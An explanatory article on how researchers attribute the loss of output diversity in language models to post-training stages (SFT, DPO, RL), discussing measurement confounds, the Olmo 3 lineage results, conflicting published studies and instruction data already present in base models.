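# Confounds in attributing diversity loss to post-training stages

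## How diversity loss is assigned to training stages

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, so the same prompt can lead to a different answer on every run. Developers train these models in several stages. After the later stages, together called post-training, repeated answers to one prompt usually resemble each other far more than they did before. Researchers call this change diversity collapse or mode collapse. It makes a model less useful to people who want alternatives, as in fiction or brainstorming, and it weakens any method that samples many attempts at a problem in the hope that one succeeds.

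Many researchers trace the loss of diversity to a specific training stage, though they disagree about which one. In each case, they measure the diversity of a model's answers before and after a stage, then attribute the difference to that stage. Most of the possible errors are in these measurements or in the conclusions people draw from the difference.

### What each stage does

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer trains the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but has no particular habit of answering questions. Ivison's University of Washington lecture slides, *Language Model Post-Training*, show such a model responding to the prompt "What is 2+2?" with more sums, as if continuing an exercise sheet. When the same prompt has question-and-answer labels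 around it, the model answers four, then adds a remark about differentiation and a passage in Chinese about the speed of light. After post-training, the model replies that 2 + 2 equals 4. Sixteen continuations from the pretrained model would probably differ a great deal, and much of the difference would have little to do with the number of ways to answer the question.

Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of data, though the term is used loosely. *OctoThinker* (2025) mentions a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and defines mid-training as a phase whose computation and data requirements fall between those of pretraining and post-training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the mix often includes code, mathematics and examples in instruction format, alongside ordinary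 pretraining text. A model can therefore be trained on questions with worked answers before the stage labelled post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token. People write some of the examples, and other models generate many of them. The model learns the form of the responses as well as their content, so if nearly every example restates the question before answering it, the model will tend to do the same.

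Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one response to the other. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The model generates no new responses during training, which is why Ivison calls DPO "offline" reinforcement learning.

In a reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model does write. It samples its own responses, a reward model (a second network trained to predict human preferences) or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model that entered the stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used this reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

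$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{RL}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $RM$ is the reward model's score, the KL term measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$, which is 0.05 in the paper, sets how strongly that movement is penalized. RLHF in the paper's title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model is trained on human preferences.

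Post-training for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models uses far less data than the training before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and then 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to prepare the model for long documents. For the 7-billion-parameter Think variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 DPO pairs and 105,000 RL prompts.

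### Checkpoints and lineages

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Anyone with the file can prompt it like a finished model, so a checkpoint from the end of each stage lets researchers test the model as it was after SFT, after DPO, and so on. The base model is the checkpoint that the developer releases as "before post-training".

A lineage is a chain of checkpoints, each trained from the weights of the previous one. One base model can start several lineages. From the Olmo 3 base, one chain runs through SFT, DPO and RL to the Think model, while the RL-Zero models go from the base straight into RL. Few developers publish every checkpoint in a chain, and some don't even publish the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, which they compare with their own model, has no released base model. Outsiders therefore have no baseline for measuring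 how much diversity it lost in post-training.

### Scoring the variety of several answers

To measure a checkpoint's diversity, a researcher samples several responses to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that spreads or concentrates the token probabilities before each token is sampled. A diversity measure then scores each set of responses. Embedding diversity, a common choice, uses a second model to convert each response into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings, and averages the distance between vectors over all pairs (120 pairs for 16 responses). A score of 0 means that the embedding model does not distinguish between the responses.

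In slides for a talk on the same work, Kirk and Mediratta illustrate the contrast with the openings of short messages. A varied set includes "Could you help" and "I'm thinking", while a set with little variety includes both "Please help me" and "Please assist me".

The same measure $D$ can answer two different questions, depending on which responses go into the set. Let $O_i$ be the set of responses to prompt $i$, and $O_i[1]$ the first response in it. Then for $N$ prompts:

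$$\text{within-prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i) \qquad\qquad \text{across-prompt} = D\big(\{O_1[1], \dots, O_N[1]\}\big)$$

A model that gives one fixed reply to each prompt has zero within-prompt diversity, but its across-prompt diversity may be high because questions about soup and tax still get different replies. A model that wrote every reply as a numbered list in the same tone would lose across-prompt diversity as well. On summaries of Reddit posts, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF had much lower within-prompt diversity than SFT, both in wording and in embeddings, while the across-prompt gap was much smaller. A third measure, based on whether responses contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference within or across prompts. The claim that RLHF reduces diversity is therefore well supported for repeated answers to one prompt but only weakly supported for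 the model's output as a whole.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the variety of finished responses from the spread of the model's predictions for a single next token, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A drop in one therefore doesn't show that the other fell at the same stage.

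### The stage ledger

A stage ledger is a table that assigns to each stage the share of the base model's diversity lost or regained there. With $D_0$ for the base model's diversity and $D_k$ for the diversity after stage $k$, the share of stage $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{D_{k-1} - D_k}{D_0}$$

A negative share means that the stage restored some diversity. Adding the shares cancels the intermediate measurements and leaves $(D_0 - D_n)/D_0$, the fraction of diversity lost over all $n$ stages.

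In an invented example, embedding diversity is 0.40 for the base model, 0.20 after SFT, 0.15 after DPO and 0.15 after RL. Measured against the base value, SFT accounts for a loss of 50%, DPO for 12.5% and RL for none. If the base reading was too high, perhaps because the researcher prompted the base model in a different format, and the comparable value was really 0.25, then SFT and DPO would each account for a loss of 20%.

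| Invented base value | SFT share | DPO share | RL share | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (as measured) | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.25 (true comparable value) | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% |

SFT's share of the loss is four times DPO's in the first row and equal to it in the second, although only the base reading, $D_0$, changed. This happens because $D_0$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the SFT share, but only in the denominator of the others. An inflated base reading therefore makes SFT look worse relative to the later stages. An error in an intermediate reading moves loss between neighbouring stages and leaves the total unchanged. With the base at 0.40, for example, an SFT reading of 0.17 instead of 0.20 would raise the SFT share to 57.5% and cut the DPO share to 5%.

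A developer who accepts the first row will rebuild the SFT data and keep the DPO pairs as they are. If the second row is right, that work addresses only half of the loss, and the other half comes from a stage the developer hasn't changed.

The loss assigned to a stage also depends on the choice of denominator. In the invented series as measured, DPO removed 0.05 of the remaining 0.20, or 25%, but the ledger lists 12.5% because it divides by the base value of 0.40. A late stage can therefore look mild simply because little diversity was left for it to remove.

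The subtraction makes sense only if the researcher measured every checkpoint under equivalent conditions. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled four checkpoints of an earlier Olmo model at the same temperature and cut the responses to each prompt to a common length. But they gave the base model bare prompts and gave the later checkpoints the same prompts inside a chat template, which adds role markers and special tokens to mark who is speaking. The drop they measured from base to SFT therefore includes any effect of the template. Identical settings don't guarantee equivalent conditions either. For example, Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

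The ledger also treats $D_0$ as free of post-training influence. Ettinger and colleagues say they included instruction data and reasoning traces in the Olmo 3 mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training. If that material narrowed the model's answers, it did so before $D_0$ was measured, and the table omits that loss. $D_0$ would then be too low as a baseline and the total loss would be understated, the opposite of the error in the invented example.

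Finally, each checkpoint must have been trained from the one listed before it. Olmo 3 Instruct has its own SFT checkpoint, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Subtracting the Instruct SFT checkpoint's diversity from the base model's therefore gives the net loss over two rounds of fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found that the second round recovered part of the diversity lost in the first, so the net figure is smaller than the first round's loss and doesn't show the recovery.

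### Where diversity fell, and why

When a loss of diversity is attributed to one factor, a confound is any other difference between the compared checkpoints that changes the measured diversity. Response length is a simple example. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful diversity differences in their first tests on instruction following, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer responses and that most diversity measures are sensitive to length. They drew their diversity results from the summarization task instead.

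Which factors are confounds depends on the claim. Careful, equivalent measurements can establish that diversity fell between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, which locates the fall within a lineage. "SFT reduces diversity" is a causal claim. The choice of examples, the amount of training and the starting checkpoint are all possible confounds for it, because the comparison doesn't separate their effects from the method's. People easily move from the first claim to the second, partly because "SFT" names both the stage and the method.

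*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three SFT checkpoints that had too little, moderate and too much training. Their token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, was 0.281, 0.184 and 0.024 respectively. Assigning diversity loss by stage would attribute all three results to SFT, although they differ greatly on this measure. The checkpoints also rank differently on another measure. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain from several attempts over a single one was 13.7 points for the undertrained checkpoint, 15.3 for the moderate one and 11.2 for the overtrained one. Attributing the loss to SFT doesn't establish whether a developer should replace the examples or just stop training sooner.

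Karouzos and colleagues compared lineages that pass through the same sequence of methods with different data, and found that the diversity loss was split differently between the stages. SFT accounted for the largest part in both Think and Instruct, but DPO removed far more diversity in Instruct than in Think. In their results, they write that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data, but at the end of their abstract they make the stronger claim that data composition determines the collapse. The weaker wording fits the design better, since the lineages also differ in where SFT began, and the researchers leave direct tests of data composition to future work.

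Identifying a cause requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. Kirk and colleagues did this in two ways for the RL stage. First, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, so the reward model shaped the output while the SFT weights stayed the same. Across prompts, the chosen responses were about as varied in wording and embeddings as ordinary SFT output, or more so, so the reward model alone cannot account for the across-prompt drop under RLHF. Second, they raised the KL penalty, which should preserve more of the SFT model's diversity by keeping the RL model closer to it, but within-prompt diversity fell further.

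## Published attributions and where they disagree

Between them, researchers have attributed the loss of diversity to every post-training stage. Studies from 2023 and 2024 focused on alignment training, especially its reward stage. In 2025, researchers attributed the loss to SFT for reasoning problems and to DPO for stories. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues measured three lineages of a single model family and found that how much each stage contributed depended on the lineage and the task.

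### Early work on the reward stage

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from many different perspectives. Hamilton attributed this to overfitting during alignment, a term that covers both instruction tuning and RLHF. Successive versions can differ in several training stages at once, so the comparison shows a trend but can't show which stage caused the loss.

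Kirk and colleagues compared SFT models with RLHF models, so they did not measure how much diversity SFT had already removed. Their work is sometimes cited for the view that RLHF causes diversity collapse, but without that measurement, it can't be used to compare RLHF's share of the loss with SFT's.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues covered each post-training step in a series of models trained in a controlled setup. A near-identical description of the work on EleutherAI's site, titled *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adds that they also compared these models with some open-weight ones. Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper as attributing diversity loss in creative tasks to the reward step, but its abstract is more cautious and doesn't say whether SFT or the reward step removed more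 diversity.

Later studies increasingly used public chains of checkpoints, in which DPO often comes between SFT and a final RL stage. This added DPO as a third possible cause of diversity loss.

### SFT in reasoning, DPO in stories

In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) attributed diversity loss in models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks to SFT. They measured Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is. During SFT, Pass@1 improved while Pass@k fell quickly, and neither RL nor self-improvement restored Pass@k. They argued that Pass@k fell because fine-tuning concentrates probability on one line of reasoning and one final answer for each question.

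It may seem odd that a model can get better at one attempt and worse at several. If $p_i$ is the chance that one sampled answer to question $i$ is correct, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

In a hypothetical test of two questions, a model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly before fine-tuning, so Pass@1 is 0.50 and Pass@8 is 0.996. After fine-tuning, it always gets the first question right but has only a 10% chance on the second. Pass@1 rises to 0.55, while Pass@8 drops to about 0.78. The model now gives mostly the same answer each time it is asked a question, and its answer to the second question is usually wrong.

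Pass@k reflects variety only if it leads to a correct answer. Eight wrong solutions that use eight different methods score zero on pass@k, though they would score well on embedding diversity.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attributed the diversity loss to DPO instead. They took 53 story premises from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, each with at least 50 human stories, and had the models write 50 stories per premise. Because base models often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story, the researchers began every response with the first 20 tokens of a human story, using 50 different openings per premise. They capped stories at 500 tokens and sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. They gave base models a plain completion prompt and tested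 instruction-tuned models with both that prompt and a chat version.

All five model families in the study lost diversity between the base and instruction-tuned versions. For the stage comparison, Peeperkorn and colleagues used two predecessors of Olmo 3, OLMo 7B 0724 and OLMo 2 7B 1124. They scored the stories in two ways:

- Three measures compare the 50 stories written for one premise. Two are versions of the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of dissimilar responses, one based on wording and the other on embeddings. The third is an entropy measure, also based on embeddings. These scores declined over the successive stages, with both SFT and DPO contributing.
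- The other measures pool the stories from all premises and compare them with the human ones. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside the region of embedding space occupied by the model's stories. MAUVE scores how closely the two sets match as distributions. On both, DPO did much more damage than SFT.

RL with automatically checked rewards, the last stage, had little effect.

The paper's claim that DPO is primarily responsible therefore rests mainly on the comparison with human stories. MAUVE is weak evidence on its own because, as Peeperkorn and colleagues point out, it falls when text gets worse as well as when it gets more alike. Recall is better evidence, but it measures coverage of what people wrote, so a checkpoint could write 50 quite different stories and still score badly if they were unlike the human ones. Some of the diversity also comes from the varied openings rather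 than the checkpoints, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

Karouzos and colleagues cite two other papers from 2025. They cite West and Potts's *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* as finding that base models produce more diverse outputs than aligned models. That finding concerns the total loss of diversity, not how much each stage contributes. They cite Guo, Shang and Clavel's *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* as finding that SFT has a minimal effect, and present their own Olmo 3 results as a challenge to that finding.

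### The design of the Olmo 3 comparison

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model, three from the Think lineage, three from Instruct and six RL-Zero models. The teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces and answers for Think's SFT. Instruct's 2.2 million SFT examples have no reasoning traces, include function calls and come from more sources than Think's, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Instruct's DPO data has about 260,000 pairs. It reuses Think's pool of prompts and adds multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

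The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Four of them have different rewards, for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. The other two are Olmo 3.1 versions of the mathematics and code models, trained for more steps.

The 15 tasks cover summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Most have 500 prompts. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, or about 120,000 per checkpoint. They removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results concern the variety of final answers. They also tested the Think models with reasoning suppressed, to separate the effect of the output format from the effect of the weights.

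The study used four measures: embedding diversity, the Vendi score, a measure of varied wording, and one based on whether responses contradict each other. The stage ledger uses only embedding diversity.

### The average ledger and the tasks behind it

The table shows the embedding diversity lost at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity, with negative numbers for gains. The tasks run from the smallest Instruct SFT share to the largest. The last column is the percentage of base diversity retained, averaged over the six RL-Zero models.

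| Task | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL | RL-Zero retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 48 | 12 | 99 |
| CRUXEval (code reasoning) | 60 | 8 | −6 | 9 | 63 | 3 | 103 |
| MATH-Geometry | 46 | −3 | −4 | 9 | 42 | −2 | 92 |
| MATH-Algebra | 63 | −5 | −1 | 10 | 42 | 9 | 95 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 70 | 8 | −11 | 20 | 53 | 1 | 71 |
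| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 53 | 2 | −1 | 24 | 19 | −1 | 93 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 80 | 6 | −6 | 37 | 44 | 0 | 94 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64 | 6 | 0 | 39 | −21 | 37 | 95 |
| Alpaca (open-ended instructions) | 56 | 7 | −9 | 47 | 15 | 2 | 76 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 56 | 6 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 | 100 |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 45 | 7 | −9 | 51 | 5 | 0 | 92 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 52 | 2 | −6 | 61 | 2 | 1 | 89 |
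| MBPP (short programs) | 72 | −1 | −1 | 62 | 13 | 2 | 94 |
| PRISM (contested questions) | 75 | 3 | −1 | 65 | 11 | 1 | 95 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 73 | 7 | −9 | 73 | 4 | 0 | 105 |
| **Average** | **62** | **4** | **−4** | **38** | **23** | **5** | **93** |

On average, Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RL. Instruct lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RL. The two lineages ended with similar shares of the original diversity, 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct, while RL-Zero kept 93%.

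The average describes individual tasks fairly well for Think but not for Instruct. In Think, SFT removed between 45% and 80% of the diversity on every task, and no later stage removed more than 13%. In Instruct, the SFT share ranges from 8% on TruthfulQA to 73% on HumanEval. SFT caused the largest loss on nine tasks and DPO on the other six. No Instruct task has a DPO share between 19% and 42%, so the average DPO share of 23% is not typical of any task.

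The paper's figure caption says that Instruct collapses at DPO, which is true of those six tasks but not of the average. The text also describes Think's larger SFT loss as uniform across the tasks, but Instruct lost more at SFT on IFEval and WildBench, and the two lineages tied on HumanEval.

In the Instruct lineage, DPO usually reduced diversity most where SFT had reduced it least. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's output is already narrow, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what it would write anyway, so the DPO update is small, while a model with more varied output has unlikely responses for DPO to suppress. They didn't test this directly, but the raw scores are consistent with a shared lower limit on diversity. After DPO, embedding diversity averaged about 0.10 in Think and 0.12 in Instruct, although the two lineages had very different diversity before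 DPO.

A floor on diversity would also affect how to read the small DPO share in Think. DPO removed about 11% of the diversity Think had left after SFT, compared with 37% for Instruct. These percentages already account for Think having less diversity to lose, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. A floor could explain it only if it were well above zero, so that DPO couldn't remove most of what remained in Think.

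GSM8K is the exception to the pattern. Instruct's embedding diversity fell from 0.172 to 0.105 at SFT, rose to 0.141 at DPO and fell to 0.078 at RL. These changes are a loss of 39%, a gain of 21% and a loss of 37% of the base value. A comparison that skipped the DPO checkpoint would have shown a loss of only 16% of the base value after SFT, missing the recovery and understating the RL loss. Accuracy rose from 73% at SFT to 77% at DPO and 80% at RL, so the gain in diversity at DPO didn't come from a less accurate model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL concentrated the model on the dominant correct strategy.

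The percentages can make small changes look large. Base diversity on GSM8K was low, so the 21-point recovery is a change of 0.036 on the embedding scale. The same change on WritingPrompts, where the base value was 0.540, would be less than 7 points. The average still gives every task equal weight.

Overlap between test and training data may be another reason losses vary between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues searched the post-training data for 13-token sequences from the tests. In Instruct's SFT data, these covered about 30% of HumanEval and 26% of WildBench, two of the tasks with the largest SFT losses. But PRISM had essentially no overlap and still lost 65%, so overlap can't be the main explanation.

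The RL-Zero averages also combine very different results. On Alpaca, the 76% average comes from three models that kept nearly all of the base model's diversity and three that kept about half. On CRUXEval, where the average is 103%, the code model kept 62%, while the instruction-following model's diversity was about double the base model's. Some of the retained diversity also reflects how little the training changed the models. On WritingPrompts, the RL-Zero models kept all of their diversity, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% of the time for the final Think and Instruct models.

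### How the studies' conditions differ

Of the five studies that compare post-training stages, no two compare the same stages on the same tasks with the same definition of diversity.

| Study | Stages compared | Tasks | What counts as diversity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT, RLHF | Reddit summaries | Wording, embeddings, contradictions | Loss at RLHF |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Each step of an RLHF or instruction-tuning pipeline | Creative tasks, as Karouzos and colleagues describe them | Token predictions, finished outputs | Steps affect the two differently |
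| Dang and colleagues | SFT, then RL or self-improvement | Reasoning | Pass@k | Loss at SFT, no recovery later |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Base, SFT, DPO, RL | Stories | Vendi scores, entropy, MAUVE, Recall | Mostly DPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Base, SFT, DPO, RL, and RL alone | 15 tasks | Embeddings for the ledger, three other measures | SFT in Think, SFT or DPO in Instruct |

Some of the disagreement about RL is probably real, because the term covers different kinds of training. Kirk and colleagues optimized against a reward model with a KL penalty, directly after SFT. The Olmo 3 RL stage comes after DPO, rewards verifiable answers and has no KL penalty. The objective in Kirk and colleagues' RLHF is closer to Olmo's DPO objective than to its RL objective, since RLHF and DPO both train on preferences. Seen that way, Kirk and colleagues' result is consistent with what Peeperkorn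 and colleagues concluded about DPO.

Measurement differences are also unlikely to explain the contrast between Think and Instruct, because the same researchers used the same sampling settings and measures for both. However, Instruct's SFT began from the Think SFT checkpoint, which makes the cause of the contrast harder to identify.

The ranking of stages within Instruct is less certain because it depends on the diversity measured for the base model. If a comparable base measurement were 15% lower on every task, SFT and DPO would have equal average shares of the loss in Instruct. In Think, it would have to be 58% lower before SFT lost its lead. A moderate mismatch in how the researchers prompted or sampled the base model could therefore change the average ranking for Instruct, but is unlikely to change it for Think.

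For reasoning, the choice of measure could account for much of the conflict. Dang and colleagues saw Pass@k fall during SFT. In the Olmo 3 data, Pass@16 (the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts) rose between the base model and Think's SFT checkpoint, from 75.6% to 78.8% on MATH-Algebra and from 50.3% to 59.5% on MATH-Geometry, while embedding diversity fell by 63% and 46% respectively. The models may also really differ, or Pass@k may have peaked partway through Olmo's SFT and then declined, which a comparison of endpoints can't detect.

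Karouzos and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Guo and colleagues to the breadth of the SFT data, but a difference in measures is just as plausible an explanation. Guo and colleagues' benchmark concerns linguistic diversity, and in Olmo 3 the variety of wording rose at SFT on several tasks where embedding diversity fell.

The most direct conflict is over stories, because Peeperkorn and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both used the WritingPrompts dataset and 7-billion-parameter models from the same developer. Peeperkorn and colleagues attributed the diversity loss to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 56% of the base diversity in Think and 49% in Instruct, while DPO removed only 6% and 9%.

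| Condition | Peeperkorn and colleagues | Karouzos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo and OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
| Story premises | 53 | 500 |
| Responses per premise | 50 | 16 |
| Openings supplied | A different human opening for each response | None described |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Length limit | 500 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Prompt format | Completion for base, completion and chat for tuned models | Not stated for each checkpoint |
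| Embedding model | jina-embeddings-v3 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
| Basis of the verdict | MAUVE and Recall against human stories, across premises | Distance between responses to one premise |

Only one of the ten conditions, top-p, clearly matches. The developer changed its post-training data between these generations, so SFT may have reduced diversity more in Olmo 3 than in its predecessors. But the difference in measures alone could also produce the reversal. SFT could make the 16 stories for one premise much more alike while the stories for all premises together still covered most of the human range, and DPO could then shrink that range without making the 16 much more alike. Both groups' results would then be correct for their own measure, and scoring a single lineage both ways would reproduce them.

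## What the base model already contains

Researchers usually measure diversity loss from the released base model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, pairs public base models with their official instruction-tuned versions and has both write stories that begin "Once upon a time". The models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining data, so these can't explain the drop in diversity between them. But the comparison misses any diversity lost before the base model was released.

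A base model can be trained on text in the style of a chat assistant. Its training data may include web pages that people wrote with a chatbot or copied from one. The developer may also deliberately add instructions, questions with answers, or written-out reasoning, usually during mid-training. The model may therefore have learned part of the post-training style before the first measurement for a stage ledger.

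### Chatbot text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026. The team scored the pages with automatic detectors, then used a statistical model to correct for false alarms and missed cases. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

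Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found a much lower figure. Pew took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026), about 10% of the pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship or editing, as did 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch.

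Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others, which should have made Pew's figure higher than theirs. More likely explanations are that Pew reported the share of pages its detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed, and that it counted only pages with "significant signs" of AI use. Pew's detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so shares near 1% may be entirely false positives.

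Neither figure is the share of chatbot text in a training set, for several reasons:

- Developers train on older snapshots. Working backwards from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates, about 11% of pages would have contained AI text in January 2025. A training set that also includes snapshots from before 2023 would have a lower share.
- AI text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for pages on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% for those on the least linked. In early 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of AI use on 9.35% of .com pages but only 0.76% of .gov pages.
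- Developers filter and repeat pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues discarded low-rated web pages and included up to seven copies of the highest-rated ones. If a quality filter happens to favour tidy AI prose, the share in the training set could be higher than on the web.

The estimates also count all AI text, not just chatbot answers. A roofing company's website may contain AI-edited sentences but nothing like a question and a chatbot's reply. Such a page could teach a model some typical phrasing, but a copied answer below a question would teach it how to respond to a prompt, which is what diversity tests measure. The share of copied answers must be smaller than that of all AI text, but nobody seems to have estimated it for the whole web, and it probably varies a lot by site. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) collects earlier estimates of AI text, including roughly 40% of articles on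 Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora, but only about 2.5% of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024.

In the supplement to its *Nature* paper on the R1 reasoning model, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that some web pages in the training data for V3 Base, the base model behind R1, contain "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also said that it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated data during the cooldown phase, the last part of pretraining. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports a similar admission to the paper's referees, with the remark that most other language models are in the same position. These statements are good evidence that V3 Base's training data included chatbot answers,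 but they don't include a figure for how many.

### Instruction data added in mid-training

Deliberate additions are easier to count if the developer publishes the recipe. Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the 100-billion-token mid-training mix for Olmo 3, and the table groups them by type. Since the total is almost exactly 100 billion tokens, each figure in billions is also approximately a percentage of the mix.

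| Type of data | Tokens (billions) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4 | Highly rated Common Crawl pages, scientific papers |
| Code | 20.0 | Public code, half of it rewritten by a model |
| Mathematics | 19.2 | New problems and rewritten web pages |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | Step-by-step solutions from GPT-4.1, o4-mini and other models |
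| Instructions | 6.1 | The Flan and Tülu 3 datasets |

Instructions and reasoning traces add up to 14.4 billion tokens, about 0.24% of the base model's training data. That share probably understates their influence, because the model trains on them near the end. When Ettinger and colleagues searched for leaked test questions, they focused on mid-training because earlier studies suggested that models memorize most strongly late in training.

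Some of this material is ordinary post-training data. The instructions include 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT set of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project. The reasoning traces include 1.9 billion tokens from a set named after QwQ, and QwQ-32B is one of the two models that wrote the SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think. The base model had therefore probably already trained on text in QwQ-32B's style before SFT. Karouzos and colleagues measured Think's 62% loss at SFT relative to this base model, which had already gone through mid-training and the long-document training that follows it.

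The base model of the predecessor, OLMo 2, was also trained on instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, reproduces the mid-training recipe, which includes 17.0 billion tokens of Flan. Flan consists largely of existing test questions rewritten as instructions using fixed templates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) attributes large gains on many benchmarks to the whole mid-training mix.

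The two studies with conflicting results on stories also used different base models. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 base, and Karouzos and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 base. Both models had already been trained on instructions, but not the same ones, so SFT may have had more diversity to remove in one than in the other.

Nobody outside the companies can draw up a table like this for Qwen or Llama. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* classes Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as "open-weight only", meaning their developers publish the weights but not the full training data. Ettinger and colleagues likewise complain that the developers of the models used in leading open studies of RL don't reveal the pretraining or mid-training data. A researcher who uses one of these models can't assume that the base is free of instruction data just because its developer published no figure for it.

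### Assistant-like behaviour in base models

If the data isn't public, researchers can look for traces of it in a base model's behaviour. For example, they can check whether the model produces the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. In small trial runs, Ettinger and colleagues trained models on the Tülu 3 instructions with and without a chat template. Models trained with the special tokens kept producing them in their answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. Ettinger and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the scoring program, which could no longer extract the answers.

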